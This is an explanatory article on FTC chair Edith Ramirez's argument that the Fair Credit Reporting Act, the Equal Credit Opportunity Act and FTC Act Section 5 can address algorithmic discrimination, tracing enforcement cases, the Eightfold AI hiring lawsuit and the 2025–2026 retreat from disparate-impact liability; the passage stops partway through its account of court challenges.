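# Edith Ramirez's view that existing law can police algorithmic discrimination

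## What Ramirez argued between 2013 and 2016

Edith Ramirez, who became chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2013, argued that existing law covers much of the discrimination that companies can commit with data and algorithms. She based this view on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Section 5 of the FTC Act. She did not claim that these laws were enough, and in the same years she asked Congress for new privacy legislation.

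The FTC enforces federal consumer protection law and shares enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. Its commissioners, up to five including the chair, decide by vote. Ramirez had been a commissioner since April 2010. She gave her own view in her speeches, while the whole Commission produced the January 2016 report, which brings the three laws together.

Both were about big data, the 2010s term for very large collections of consumer data and the software that draws predictions from them. Companies used it to decide who would see an advertisement and to make eligibility decisions, which determine whether, or on what terms, a person gets credit, insurance, a job, housing or a similar benefit.

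| Law | What it covers | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Consumer reports: information about a consumer that a reporting agency supplies for use in an eligibility decision | Consumer reporting agencies (companies that compile and sell such reports) and the businesses that use the reports | Agencies must take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and let people see and correct their files. Users must send an adverse action notice to anyone they refuse, or offer worse terms, because of a report |
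| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Credit | Creditors | No discrimination by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance; specific reasons for a refusal |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce | Most companies, with exceptions that include banks, federal credit unions and airlines | No misleading consumers on matters important to them; no substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |

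Of the three, only the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a discrimination law. The Fair Credit Reporting Act helps indirectly, since a person who learns that they lost a job because of a report can check it for mistakes. Section 5 is a general rule about harm to consumers, and applying it to discrimination requires a further argument.

Discrimination laws cover particular traits, such as race, sex or age, called protected characteristics. A plaintiff usually has to show either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group and either lacks a sufficient business justification or has a less harmful alternative. The FTC's *Big Data* (2016), a report issued under Ramirez, gives an example of each from hiring. An employer may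 not disfavor a protected group because the data show that its members are more likely to quit within five years. An employer whose software never considers sex, but still screens out more women than men, may have to justify the screening.

Those two examples fall outside the FTC's discrimination powers. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces the main laws against discrimination at work, including Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the Justice Department also enforces. The Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Justice Department enforce the Fair Housing Act. The FTC does enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but it shares that job with the Justice Department, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and other agencies. If hiring software rejects Black applicants, the FTC has no employment discrimination law to invoke, though it may have a Fair Credit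 Reporting Act case against the company that sold the applicants' profiles to the employer.

### The Aspen speech

Ramirez set out the basis for her view in *The Privacy Challenges of Big Data*, a speech she gave on August 19, 2013, at the Technology Policy Institute's forum in Aspen, Colorado. She addressed a common doubt about whether any government body could protect consumers when technology was moving so fast, and she thought one could. Big data might be transformative, but its challenges were not "novel or beyond the ability of our legal institutions to respond". She saw them as familiar problems on a larger scale, with familiar remedies.

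Ramirez then described the agency's tools in the speech. Under Section 5, the FTC had accused Google, Facebook and Myspace of deceiving users by breaking promises about their data, and had brought more than 40 data security cases. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, Ramirez said, "can be seen as the first 'big data' privacy law". Congress had passed it out of worry that the growing databases of the 1970s could harm consumers in ways they would never see. That worry remained as the technology changed. The act's remedy was to tell people when a report had counted against them and let them correct it, which did not depend on the technology used to store the file.

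Ramirez raised discrimination only in the last of five hazards she listed. The first four were indiscriminate collection, the loss of consumer choice, data breaches and behind-the-scenes profiling by data brokers, companies that gather and sell information about people. The fifth was what she called "data determinism", judging people by possibly unwarranted inferences and correlations instead of concrete facts. A person might look like a poor credit risk or an unsuitable job candidate because an algorithm has found that similar people tend to be.

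Ramirez accepted that this can make sense for the company. If the algorithm is sound, the company will usually make the right call, and it may be content with one error in ten or one in a hundred. But a lender that scores a million applicants would misjudge 10,000 people at one error in a hundred, and 100,000 at one in ten. To a consumer who is misjudged, Ramirez said, the result may feel like "arbitrariness-by-algorithm".

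Ramirez did not conclude that companies should stop using algorithms, because people also decide badly, from incomplete information or irrational bias, and data might improve on their decisions. But she argued that the built-in errors made it necessary to have transparency, oversight and a way for people to get wrong decisions corrected. At the very least, companies had to make sure that their algorithms were not sorting people, even by accident, by traits that the law or shared ethical standards put off limits. Her examples were gender, sexual orientation, race and ethnicity.

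That last demand goes further than the statutes. Ramirez cited no law for it, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the speech does not mention, does not list sexual orientation as a protected characteristic. The laws the speech presents as the FTC's own tools are Section 5, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a children's privacy statute. So the Aspen speech is good evidence that Ramirez thought existing institutions could cope with big data, but weaker evidence that she thought existing law could police algorithmic discrimination. She and the Commission made that argument in more detail later.

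The speech also contains a reason to doubt her position. Ramirez called the Fair Credit Reporting Act "a classic use restriction", a rule about what companies may do with data once they have it. Some in the industry wanted to rely on such rules and drop limits on collection. She replied that use restrictions are hard to enforce because so many companies handle the same data that it is often difficult to identify who misused it. She was talking about privacy, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also governs how companies use information, and a rejected applicant may have just as much trouble finding out which piece of data led to the rejection.

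This is partly why Ramirez wanted new laws as well as more enforcement. In Aspen she renewed the FTC's call for baseline privacy legislation and for the power to fine companies with poor data security. The law firm Ropes & Gray reported in *Federal Trade Commission Chairwoman Calls for Increased Scrutiny of Privacy Practices* (2013) that she called for privacy legislation and signaled that the FTC would step up enforcement of existing statutes.

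### "Discrimination by algorithm"

Discrimination had become more central to Ramirez's argument by May 2014, when she spoke to the Media Institute, a nonprofit in Washington, a week after the White House published its own study of big data. According to The Regulatory Review's *FTC Chair Edith Ramirez Outlines Agenda on "Big Data"*, she warned that companies might use "facially neutral algorithms" to discriminate against low-income and economically vulnerable people, and called this "discrimination by algorithm". A company could do this without refusing anyone outright, by sorting its customers into groups and giving them different prices, products or levels of service. She again asked Congress to act, this time by requiring companies to tell consumers about data breaches and by allowing fines for companies that fail to take reasonable security measures. She also hoped that a coming FTC study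 of data brokers would lead to legislation.

The phrase "algorithmic discrimination" covers two different complaints. An algorithm that uses no protected characteristic can still disadvantage Black borrowers, and disparate impact law addresses that harm. An algorithm can also disadvantage poor people of every race. Low income is not a protected characteristic under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which protects people who receive public assistance but otherwise lets lenders consider an applicant's income. Much of what worried Ramirez was this second kind of harm, which discrimination laws do little to address.

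On September 15, 2014, the FTC held a workshop on the subject, "Big Data: A Tool for Inclusion or Exclusion?" According to the transcript, the FTC's *Big Data* (2014), Ramirez opened the workshop by asking whether sorting consumers is discrimination at all. She said that in one sense it is, since businesses use big data to tell people apart. The question for the workshop was when this becomes unfair, biased or illegal. ZwillGen (2014), another law firm, understood her phrase to cover systems that work against a group, whether by design or inadvertently.

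As an example of possible harm, Ramirez cited research by Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor who was then the FTC's chief technologist. Sweeney had found that web searches for distinctively black names were 25 percent more likely to bring up an advertisement suggesting an arrest record than searches for distinctively white names, whether or not the person had one. Such an advertisement could seriously hurt a job applicant. The study did not establish why the algorithm behaved this way, so it leaves open who, if anyone, had broken a law. Ramirez also gave a hopeful example from New York City, which was combining eviction and shelter records to find families close to homelessness and sending social workers to them.

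Nextgov's *FTC Investigates 'Discrimination by Algorithm'* (2014) called the workshop a "warning shot" and said the agency would crack down on companies that used big data to target poor and minority consumers unfairly. Ramirez is more tentative in the transcript. She promised "vigorous enforcement" wherever big data practices broke existing law, and cited a recent Fair Credit Reporting Act case. But she also relayed a concern raised at an FTC seminar that March, that some new predictive scores might fall outside both that act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act while affecting people's access to credit, housing, jobs and insurance.

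Ramirez gave the example of a company lowering her credit limit. The Fair Credit Reporting Act protects her if the company relies on a score that reflects her own credit history, but she said the act's application "may be less clear" if it relies on the scores of a group she belongs to. She therefore wanted the workshop to help agencies enforce existing laws and to "help identify any gaps in current law and ways to fill them".

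### The January 2016 report

The Commission published its report on January 6, 2016, drawing on the workshop, the March 2014 seminar, public comments and recent research. The report divided the life of big data into collection, compilation, analysis and use, and covered only use. The Commission had covered the other stages in its 2014 study of data brokers. The report considered only commercial uses of consumer information, and mainly their effects on low-income and underserved people.

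The Commission's report finally discussed the three laws together, as laws that "may apply" to big data. Its wording was cautious, and it repeated under each law that coverage of a given practice depends on the facts of the case. In answer to Ramirez's question about group scores, the Commission said it would likely treat some of them as consumer reports. But it no longer looked for gaps in the law. It acknowledged that the laws "do not address every potential misuse" but wrote that the report was "not intended to identify legal or policy gaps". The law firm BakerHostetler told clients that industry could "take comfort" in how little the Commission had stretched current law.

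The report supports the claim that existing law applies to a good deal of algorithmic discrimination, but it cannot show that existing law is enough, because the Commission chose not to examine that question.

Alongside a checklist for complying with the law, the Commission put four broader questions to companies:

- How representative is the data? Hurricane Sandy produced more than 20 million tweets in 2012, and more of them came from Manhattan than from anywhere else. Few came from harder-hit places such as Coney Island and Rockaway, where fewer people had smartphones and the power was out. Anyone sending help by tweet count would have sent it to the wrong place.
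- Does the model account for biases? One hospital built a computer model to pick out good medical school applicants from the records of earlier students, and the model reproduced the prejudices of earlier admissions decisions.
- How accurate are the predictions? Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from search terms. It did well at first and very badly later, possibly because news stories about flu also make people search for it.
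- Does relying on the data raise ethical or fairness concerns? One company found that employees who live near their work stay longer. Another left the factor out of its hiring algorithm, because neighborhoods differ in their racial makeup.

Under the third question, the Commission returned to Ramirez's point about errors. If only 30 percent of diaper buyers respond to an advertisement for baby formula, the other 70 percent can throw it away. An error is more serious if a fraud detection tool flags people as risky because they do not use social media, and a phone company then demands documents that some of them do not have. Those people may never learn why they could not get a contract.

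The answers to these questions were up to the companies. In *Big Data Can Be Used To Violate Civil Rights Laws* (2016), the American Civil Liberties Union welcomed the report but thought that audits by companies and outside groups were as necessary as ever.

### The case from competition

The Commission voted 4–0 to issue the report, but Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen attached a separate statement. She thought concerns about inaccurate data were legitimate but failed to account for market forces. Businesses use big data because they want to be more accurate, she argued. A lender that wrongly rejects a group of good borrowers loses money, and a rival with a better algorithm can win those customers. Poorer people may gain the most from this. Nearly all creditworthy people with high incomes already have credit files, but safe borrowers on low incomes often have thin files or none, and big data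 can help lenders find them. Ohlhausen wanted claims of harm tested "with economic reasoning and empirical evidence", and feared that too much attention to hypothetical harms would discourage useful tools.

Two free-market groups, TechFreedom and the International Center for Law & Economics, had made a similar case in a comment to the FTC after the workshop. They argued that larger data sets help companies distinguish superficial traits, such as race and sex, from traits that matter to a lender, such as reliability. They cited credit scoring as a precedent because it had replaced the judgment of individual bankers, and their biases, with a calculation of risk. On this view, more data reduces the kind of discrimination that the law condemns.

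The same comment made a stronger complaint about the workshop. TechFreedom's *FTC Big Data Workshop Missed the Mark* quotes its objection that the event failed to provide what was needed to determine what the FTC could do under existing authority and "where legal gaps might exist". The panels included no one from the FTC's own division for enforcing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act or from the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. Ramirez had asked for an analysis of existing authority and legal gaps in her opening remarks, but the 2016 report did not supply it.

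The argument from competition is strongest where a company's mistakes are large and cost it money. It is weaker for the 10,000 people in the example above. A lender that is right 99 times in 100 may decide that removing the last error would cost too much. As Ramirez argued in Aspen, an error rate that a company can tolerate may still be unfair to the person it misjudges. A competing lender helps that person only if its model makes different mistakes, which is unlikely if both lenders buy the same score. Competition also doesn't deter discrimination that is profitable. The employer in the Commission's example may be right that members of a protected group quit sooner, but the law still forbids holding it against them.

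## The Fair Credit Reporting Act: when a score counts as a consumer report

In 1970, Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Ramirez called the first big data privacy law. The Act regulates an algorithm's score as a consumer report only if the score meets three conditions.

The first requirement is that the information bears on a consumer's creditworthiness, character, reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. This is easy to satisfy. The FTC noted in its 2016 report that, twenty years earlier, a federal appeals court had said almost any information about a consumer arguably does so. A shopping history or a record of someone's social media activity would meet the requirement.

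The information must also come from a consumer reporting agency. The act defines an agency as anyone who, for a fee or on a cooperative nonprofit basis, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply consumer reports to others. Because evaluating is enough, a company that only scores data collected by others can qualify. The definition is somewhat circular, since a consumer report is itself defined as something an agency supplies. In practice, a lot depends on the remaining condition, which concerns the information's purpose.

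To count as a consumer report, information must be used, or expected to be used, as a factor in an eligibility decision, though it need not be the only factor. A profile of a person can therefore be a consumer report when a landlord buys it to screen a tenant, but may fall outside the act when someone buys it to find an old school friend.

If a score is a consumer report, the agency that sells it takes on the act's duties of accuracy, access and correction. It must also name its sources to people who ask for their files, and it may sell reports only for permitted purposes, such as decisions about credit, jobs, insurance or housing.

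Businesses that buy reports have duties too. Besides adverse action notices, they must send a "risk-based pricing" notice to people they charge more for credit or insurance because of a report. *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc* (2026), a complaint by two job seekers against a hiring software company, lists further duties for employers. An employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, get their authorization, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it.

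### Four enforcement cases

The Commission's 2016 report relied on four cases to show how far the act extends. Two were against companies that sold profiles of people.

Spokeo, an online data broker, gathered personal information from hundreds of sources, including social networks, and merged it into profiles that gave a person's name, address, age range, hobbies, ethnicity and religion. According to the FTC's complaint, Spokeo marketed the profiles to human resources departments for use in hiring. The FTC charged that this made Spokeo a consumer reporting agency and that it had ignored its duties as one. Spokeo settled in June 2012 and paid $800,000. Ramirez was then a commissioner and became chair nine months later.

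Instant Checkmate, another data broker, paid $550,000 to settle a similar case in 2014, when Ramirez was chair. The FTC alleged that it had advertised its data for screening employees and tenants on its website and in blog posts. It had also bought Google ads that appeared when people searched for background checks on "nannies," "babysitters," "maids" and "housekeepers."

Both companies had posted disclaimers stating that they were not consumer reporting agencies and that customers could not use the data for eligibility decisions. The disclaimers did not protect them, because coverage under the act depends on the expected use of the information. A company that advertises to people checking up on a nanny has good reason to expect that some of them will use its data for hiring.

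A company also doesn't come under the act just by calling itself a consumer reporting agency. The Retail Equation describes itself as one, but a court concluded in 2022 that the reports it gave retailers to combat fraud fell outside the act because the retailers had not given the plaintiffs credit by deferring a payment or debt, according to Inside Class Actions' *Court grants in part dismissal of certain privacy claims including CCPA claim* (2022).

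The FTC's other two cases, both from Ramirez's time as chair, concerned companies that used consumer reports. Time Warner Cable used them to decide which customers had to pay a deposit. The FTC alleged that the company had not sent those customers risk-based pricing notices, and Time Warner Cable paid $1.9 million in 2013. Sprint charged customers with lower credit scores an extra monthly fee, and the FTC alleged that Sprint's notices to them were inadequate. Sprint paid $2.95 million in 2015 and had to send corrected notices to customers who had received incomplete ones.

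These cases support part of the claim that existing law was ready for big data. Spokeo's profiles came partly from social networks, and neither Sprint nor Time Warner Cable was a bank. But all four cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the FTC's reading of the act. None involved a score that predicted a person's behavior from unconventional data, the practice that worried Ramirez. Spokeo's profiles listed ethnicity and religion, but according to the FTC's 2016 report, the agency's case rested on Spokeo's marketing to recruiters and its failure to follow the act's procedures.

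### A score without a name

The Commission addressed predictive scores with a hypothetical example. A traditional credit score compares a person's record of paying debts with the records of earlier borrowers. Some newer scores make the same sort of comparison using other facts, such as where people live or shop.

In the example, a company asks a credit applicant for her zip code and for information about her social media use and shopping. It removes her name and other identifying details, then sends the application to an analytics firm. The firm assesses the creditworthiness of people in that zip code with similar social media and shopping habits. It sends back a score, a grade or a recommendation, knowing that the company will use it for a credit decision.

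The analytics firm could argue that it reported on a group and does not know who the applicant is. The Commission said it would likely treat the score as a consumer report anyway. The company starts with facts about one applicant, obtains an analysis of people who resemble her, and uses it to make a decision about her.

In a 2011 report on forty years of experience with the act, FTC staff wrote that information that does not identify a specific consumer is not a consumer report, even if a company uses it partly to determine eligibility. In footnote 85 of the 2016 report, the Commission said it did not believe this was accurate. If someone prepares a report for eligibility purposes "with reference to a particular consumer or set of particular consumers", such as people who have applied for credit, removing their names makes no difference.

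This largely answers the doubt that Ramirez raised at the 2014 workshop about scores based on groups. If the staff's reading had stood, companies could have avoided the act by deleting a name before sending an application. But the Commission was only explaining how it expected to use its enforcement powers, and a court could still disagree.

The Commission also described two situations in which the act would apply much less. In one, an analytics firm publishes an average credit score for every zip code in the country. A store finds the list through a search engine and uses it to set its general lending policy. The Commission would likely not call the list a consumer report, because nobody prepared it with a particular consumer in mind. If the store turns an applicant down because of the list, it must disclose the nature of the information only if the applicant asks in writing, and the applicant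 has no right to have the list corrected.

The act exempts a company that makes decisions about its customers with data from its own dealings with them. So whether the act covers Ramirez's example of a lowered credit limit depends on who calculates the score. If a card company buys the score from an outside firm, that firm is probably selling consumer reports. If the card company calculates the score from its own records, the customer may suffer the same loss without the act's protections. But the Commission limited the exemption. An unaffiliated firm that regularly evaluates other companies' own data to help them make eligibility decisions would likely be a consumer reporting agency.

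### Accurate scores with unequal effects

Even when the act covers a score, it does not forbid discrimination. Suppose a lender buys a score that depends partly on zip code, which can be a proxy for race. If the firm that produces the score has every address right and the lender sends every notice on time, both can comply with the act even though the lender, relying on the score, rejects far more Black applicants than white ones. A rejected applicant can check the file but will find no mistake to correct.

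The duty of accuracy can apply, within limits, to a score as well as to the facts behind it. In August 2026 a federal court in Georgia gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement over scores that a credit reporting agency issued during about three weeks in 2022. Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs alleged a coding error had changed some scores. They were comparing those scores with the ones the agency's software should have produced. That comparison can't show that a score is unfair when the software works as intended.

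The case for the act is that people cannot contest a score they never learn about. When Congress passed the law, the Senate committee explained in its report that people who do not know a report has cost them a job or a loan have no chance to tell their side. In the 1970 debate, one speaker warned of lives reduced to "impersonal 'blips' and keypunch holes in a stolid and unthinking machine". People who receive a notice at least learn that a report counted against them and where it came from, so those who suspect discrimination know which company's score to challenge.

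This helps, but it is only a small part of what a discrimination claim needs. Showing disparate impact requires comparing groups, and an applicant's own file does not show how other applicants scored. The act does refer to discrimination in its hiring rules, which require an employer to certify, before an agency may supply a report, that it will not use the information in violation of equal employment opportunity law. That prohibition comes from other statutes, which the FTC does not enforce.

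### AI scores in 2025 and 2026

The federal interpretation of the act widened in 2024 and then narrowed again. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which also enforces the act, issued guidance that year on algorithmic scores for hiring and promotion. Under this guidance, a company could count as assembling or evaluating consumer information if it collected data to train an algorithm that scores workers for employers. In December 2024, the CFPB proposed a rule that would have widened the definition of "consumer report" and brought more data brokers under the act.

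The CFPB abandoned both after the change of administration in 2025. JD Supra's *CFPB Withdraws Proposed FCRA Data Broker Rule*, whose author thought the proposal improper, reports that the agency concluded a rule was not "necessary or appropriate at this time". Consumer Reports' *CFPB withdraws proposed rule that would have prevented data brokers from selling* objects that people would stay "in the dark" about what data brokers sell and could not make sure it was fair and accurate.

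The CFPB also largely suspended its enforcement and rulemaking on credit reporting in 2025, despite receiving a record number of complaints about it, according to Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). That October it published an interpretive rule, *Fair Credit Reporting Act Preemption of State Laws* (2025), stating that the act generally overrides state laws on broad areas of credit reporting. If courts agree, states will have less room to regulate credit reporting where the CFPB does not.

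None of this changed the statute, which allows private lawsuits. On January 20, 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a class action against Eightfold in a California state court under the federal act and two California laws. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal in December 2025. She got no interview, and she says nobody told her about a report or showed her one.

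According to the complaint, Eightfold's software gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5. The software compares the résumé with the job description and estimates factors such as the applicant's likely next job titles and resemblance to people who have done the job well. It then combines these into a prediction derived from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs. The plaintiffs allege that the software also draws on outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and that employers often discard low-ranked applications unread. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert".

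Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April, arguing that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It says its platform works with data that candidates chose to share or its customers provided. ZwillGen thought a court might accept this sort of argument if the data came largely from employers, or if the software was integrated into their own decision-making.

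The FTC's 2016 report favors the plaintiffs on this point. In the Commission's main example, the applicant provides all the information about herself, and the score is still likely to be a consumer report. The Commission also thought that an outside firm could be a consumer reporting agency even when it evaluated only its customers' own data. On that reading, Eightfold could lose even if it is right about where the data comes from, but the judge doesn't have to follow the Commission.

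Eightfold had the case moved to federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on the motion on August 4. She had not ruled by about September, when Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI regulation in 2026* (2026) described the case. Polenberg argued in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) that courts should leave hiring software to legislators rather than stretch decades-old consumer reporting laws to cover it. The plaintiffs reply that no stretching is needed because the act has no exemption for AI.

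The plaintiffs do not have to prove that the Match Score is biased. That makes their case easier to win, but winning would not establish whether the score disadvantages any group. Applicants have raised that question about another company's screening software in *Mobley v. Workday*. Epstein Becker Green reports that the court has allowed claims under federal employment discrimination laws to proceed.

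## The Equal Credit Opportunity Act: when a lending model discriminates

Unlike the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act makes discrimination itself illegal. Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race and the other characteristics it now protects. The act applies to every aspect of a credit transaction, so it covers decisions to deny credit as well as the interest rates and credit limits a model sets.

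In its 2016 report, the FTC applied both theories of discrimination to lending. Its example of disparate treatment was a lender whose data show that single people are less likely than married people to repay. The lender may not turn single people away or offer them worse terms, even if the data are accurate.

Its example of disparate impact was a company that bases credit decisions on zip codes and may therefore reject far more people from one ethnic group than another. Even if the practice serves a legitimate business need, it may violate the act if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

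### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two ethnic groups, A and B. It can use a model that includes zip codes or an otherwise identical model without them.

| | With zip codes | Without zip codes |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |
| Group B approved | 420 of 1,000 (42%) | 520 of 1,000 (52%) |
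| Gap | 18 points | 7 points |
| Total loans | 1,020 | 1,110 |
| Defaults | 51 (5.0%) | 57 (5.1%) |

Suppose the lender uses the zip codes and a rejected applicant from group B sues. The applicant must first show that a particular policy causes a disparity. The gap in approval rates is 18 points, which would almost never arise by chance in groups of this size. Without the zip codes, the gap falls to 7 points, so they account for 11. The remaining 7 points have some other cause, perhaps differences in income or debt, and the applicant would have to identify another policy to challenge them.

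The lender must then justify using zip codes. It has a legitimate need to predict who will repay, and it can show that using zip codes slightly lowers the default rate.

The applicant can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. The model without zip codes approves 100 more people from group B and 10 fewer from group A, with nearly the same default rate. It may also be more profitable. It adds 84 loans that borrowers repay and six that they don't, so if the loans are alike, the lender makes more money unless a default costs more than 14 times what a repaid loan earns. The lender would probably lose under the law as the Commission described it in 2016.

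If the model without zip codes makes more money, competition may push the lender to adopt it without a lawsuit. Disparate impact law matters more when an alternative model costs slightly more or the lender never looks for one.

### Accuracy as a justification

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who spoke at the FTC's 2014 workshop, raises a serious objection to relying on disparate impact law. The paper is about employment law, where an employer can defend a hiring practice by showing that it predicts something relevant to the job. Data mining is designed to find such predictors, so a model may satisfy the business-need test just because it predicts well, even if the pattern it found results from past prejudice.

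The same reasoning applies to credit. Zip codes may predict default partly because earlier discrimination left some neighborhoods poorer, but they still predict it. If the test ended with the lender's justification, a lender with an accurate model would usually win.

An accurate model can still be unlawful if another model would meet the same business need with less harm to a protected group. Such alternatives are easier to find with software, because a lender can often train several models that are about equally accurate but approve different people. Retraining loan officers several times to compare the results would be much harder.

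This reply has merit, but somebody has to build the alternative, and a rejected applicant usually doesn't have the lender's data. Courts also have to decide how well the alternative must serve the lender's goals. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that an alternative to an employer's practice must serve the employer's goals "just as well". If a court applied that standard strictly to the invented lender, the increase in defaults from 5.0 to 5.1 percent might defeat the claim.

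### The FTC's lending cases

The FTC had dozens of settlements under the act, but the 2016 report cites no case about an algorithm. For disparate impact, the report relies on two mortgage cases, against Gateway in December 2008 and Golden Empire in May 2009. The FTC alleged that each lender had failed to monitor its loan officers properly and that minority borrowers had paid more than non-Latino white borrowers as a result. It said the differences were statistically significant and that no legitimate risk factor or credit characteristic explained them. Both lenders settled. The FTC had filed both cases before Ramirez became a commissioner.

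These cases support the claim that the act covers unequal results as well as open bias, but they are less helpful for judging a model. The FTC argued that nothing legitimate explained the higher prices, whereas a lender with a model can usually point to the variables behind its decisions and show that they predict default. Neither case tested whether that defense would be enough.

Two older disparate treatment cases, both from 1999, involved practices that a lender could write into a program. The government accused Franklin Acceptance of leaving out public assistance income when it decided whether to lend, and Ford Motor Credit of combining the incomes of married joint applicants but not those of unmarried ones. The act would also forbid either practice if a program carried it out.

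The FTC does not appear to have brought a case alleging discrimination by an algorithm while Ramirez was chair. *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, which reviews the agency's past use of disparate impact, mentions none from those years. The statement is not a full list of cases, but the Commission was trying in 2016 to show companies that existing law applied to big data, and it would have had good reason to mention such a case.

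### Targeted credit advertising

A lender can also steer people before they apply. The Commission imagined data showing that single women are more likely than others to apply for subprime credit, which carries higher interest rates. A lender that barred single women from its prime credit card would clearly violate the act. A less obvious case is a single woman who would qualify for the prime card but sees advertisements only for the subprime one.

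The Commission answered that advertising an offer to a particular community is unlikely by itself to violate the act in most cases, if anyone may apply. The advertising could become part of a violation if it led to disparate treatment or an unjustified disparate impact in the lending that followed. The Justice Department had sometimes cited a lender's choice of where to advertise as evidence of discrimination.

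The Commission also pointed to Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act. The rule barred lenders from making statements that would discourage a reasonable person, on the basis of a protected characteristic, from applying. This ban fits an advertisement that discourages people better than one they never see. The woman in the Commission's example doesn't know she could get the prime card, but she has received no statement discouraging her from applying for it.

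### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

On April 23, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that include it. That July, the FTC dropped a credit discrimination claim against Asbury Automotive, a group of car dealers. The commissioners said that they lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could have continued only on a disparate-impact theory.

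The CFPB, which has been responsible for Regulation B since 2011, published a new version of the rule on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21. The new version states that the act does not recognize an "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact, whereas the old one stated that Congress intended such a test. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the act's regulator had taken this position.

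In the notice accompanying the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB relied on *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision that allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Court held that a discrimination law permits such claims when its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the actors' mindset, and when that reading fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Court read those words as describing a result. The main federal law against job discrimination refers to practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee.

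The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase. It forbids a creditor to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of a protected characteristic. The CFPB concluded that this wording covers only intentional discrimination. It also argued that disparate-impact liability could undermine the act by encouraging lenders to consider race when designing policies, and could discourage them from trying cheaper or more innovative methods.

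The strongest evidence on the other side comes from 1976, when Congress added race to the act. A Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". It named *Griggs*, the 1971 Supreme Court decision that established disparate impact in employment law, as a guide. The CFPB acknowledged this history but gave more weight to the text. The FTC later added that the key words date from 1974, so the views of the 1976 Congress are little help in interpreting them. That seems to dismiss the history too easily, because by the CFPB's own account Congress reenacted the whole act in 1976, and the committee was explaining the law that Congress was about to pass.

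The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most commenters opposed it, including state attorneys general, members of Congress and consumer advocates. Some argued that the phrase "on the basis of" can itself cover effects, and that the Supreme Court had allowed disparate-impact claims under laws with similar wording. Many thought the disparate-impact theory was becoming more important as lenders adopted artificial intelligence. Others objected to a 30-day comment period that ran over Thanksgiving. Supporters, many of them from industry, replied that lenders already want to lend to all creditworthy people and that disparate treatment law protects consumers well enough. The CFPB adopted the rule as proposed, answering objections about its likely effects by saying that "policy cannot override the law".

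On the text alone, the CFPB has the better argument. Winnie Taylor supports disparate-impact liability in lending, but the FTC quotes her conceding in 2018 that the analysis in *Inclusive Communities* does not support it under this act. Still, neither the Supreme Court nor any federal appeals court has decided the question. Some district courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the act, though according to the FTC none applied the 2015 test from *Inclusive Communities*.

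The dispute exposes a weakness in the Commission's 2016 position, which depended heavily on a regulation that a later administration could rewrite. The Commission presented disparate impact in credit as a matter of existing law, but it cited Regulation B and a 1994 policy statement by several agencies, not the text of the act.

The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants to statements of an intent to discriminate. Encouraging one group to apply does not count as discouraging others, so a lender can advertise its prime card only to married people without violating this part of the rule. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, which are meant to help people who would otherwise struggle to get loans.

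On August 7, 2026, the FTC announced that it had voted 2–0 to stop bringing disparate-impact claims under any law. It thereby gave up the theory behind its cases against Gateway and Golden Empire, but said it would continue to bring disparate-treatment cases under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

### The court challenges

Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the new Regulation B. Two nonprofits, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first suit in Washington on May 27, 2026, with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) describes BLDS as a provider of statistical analysis to banks and government bodies, and SolasAI as a software developer.

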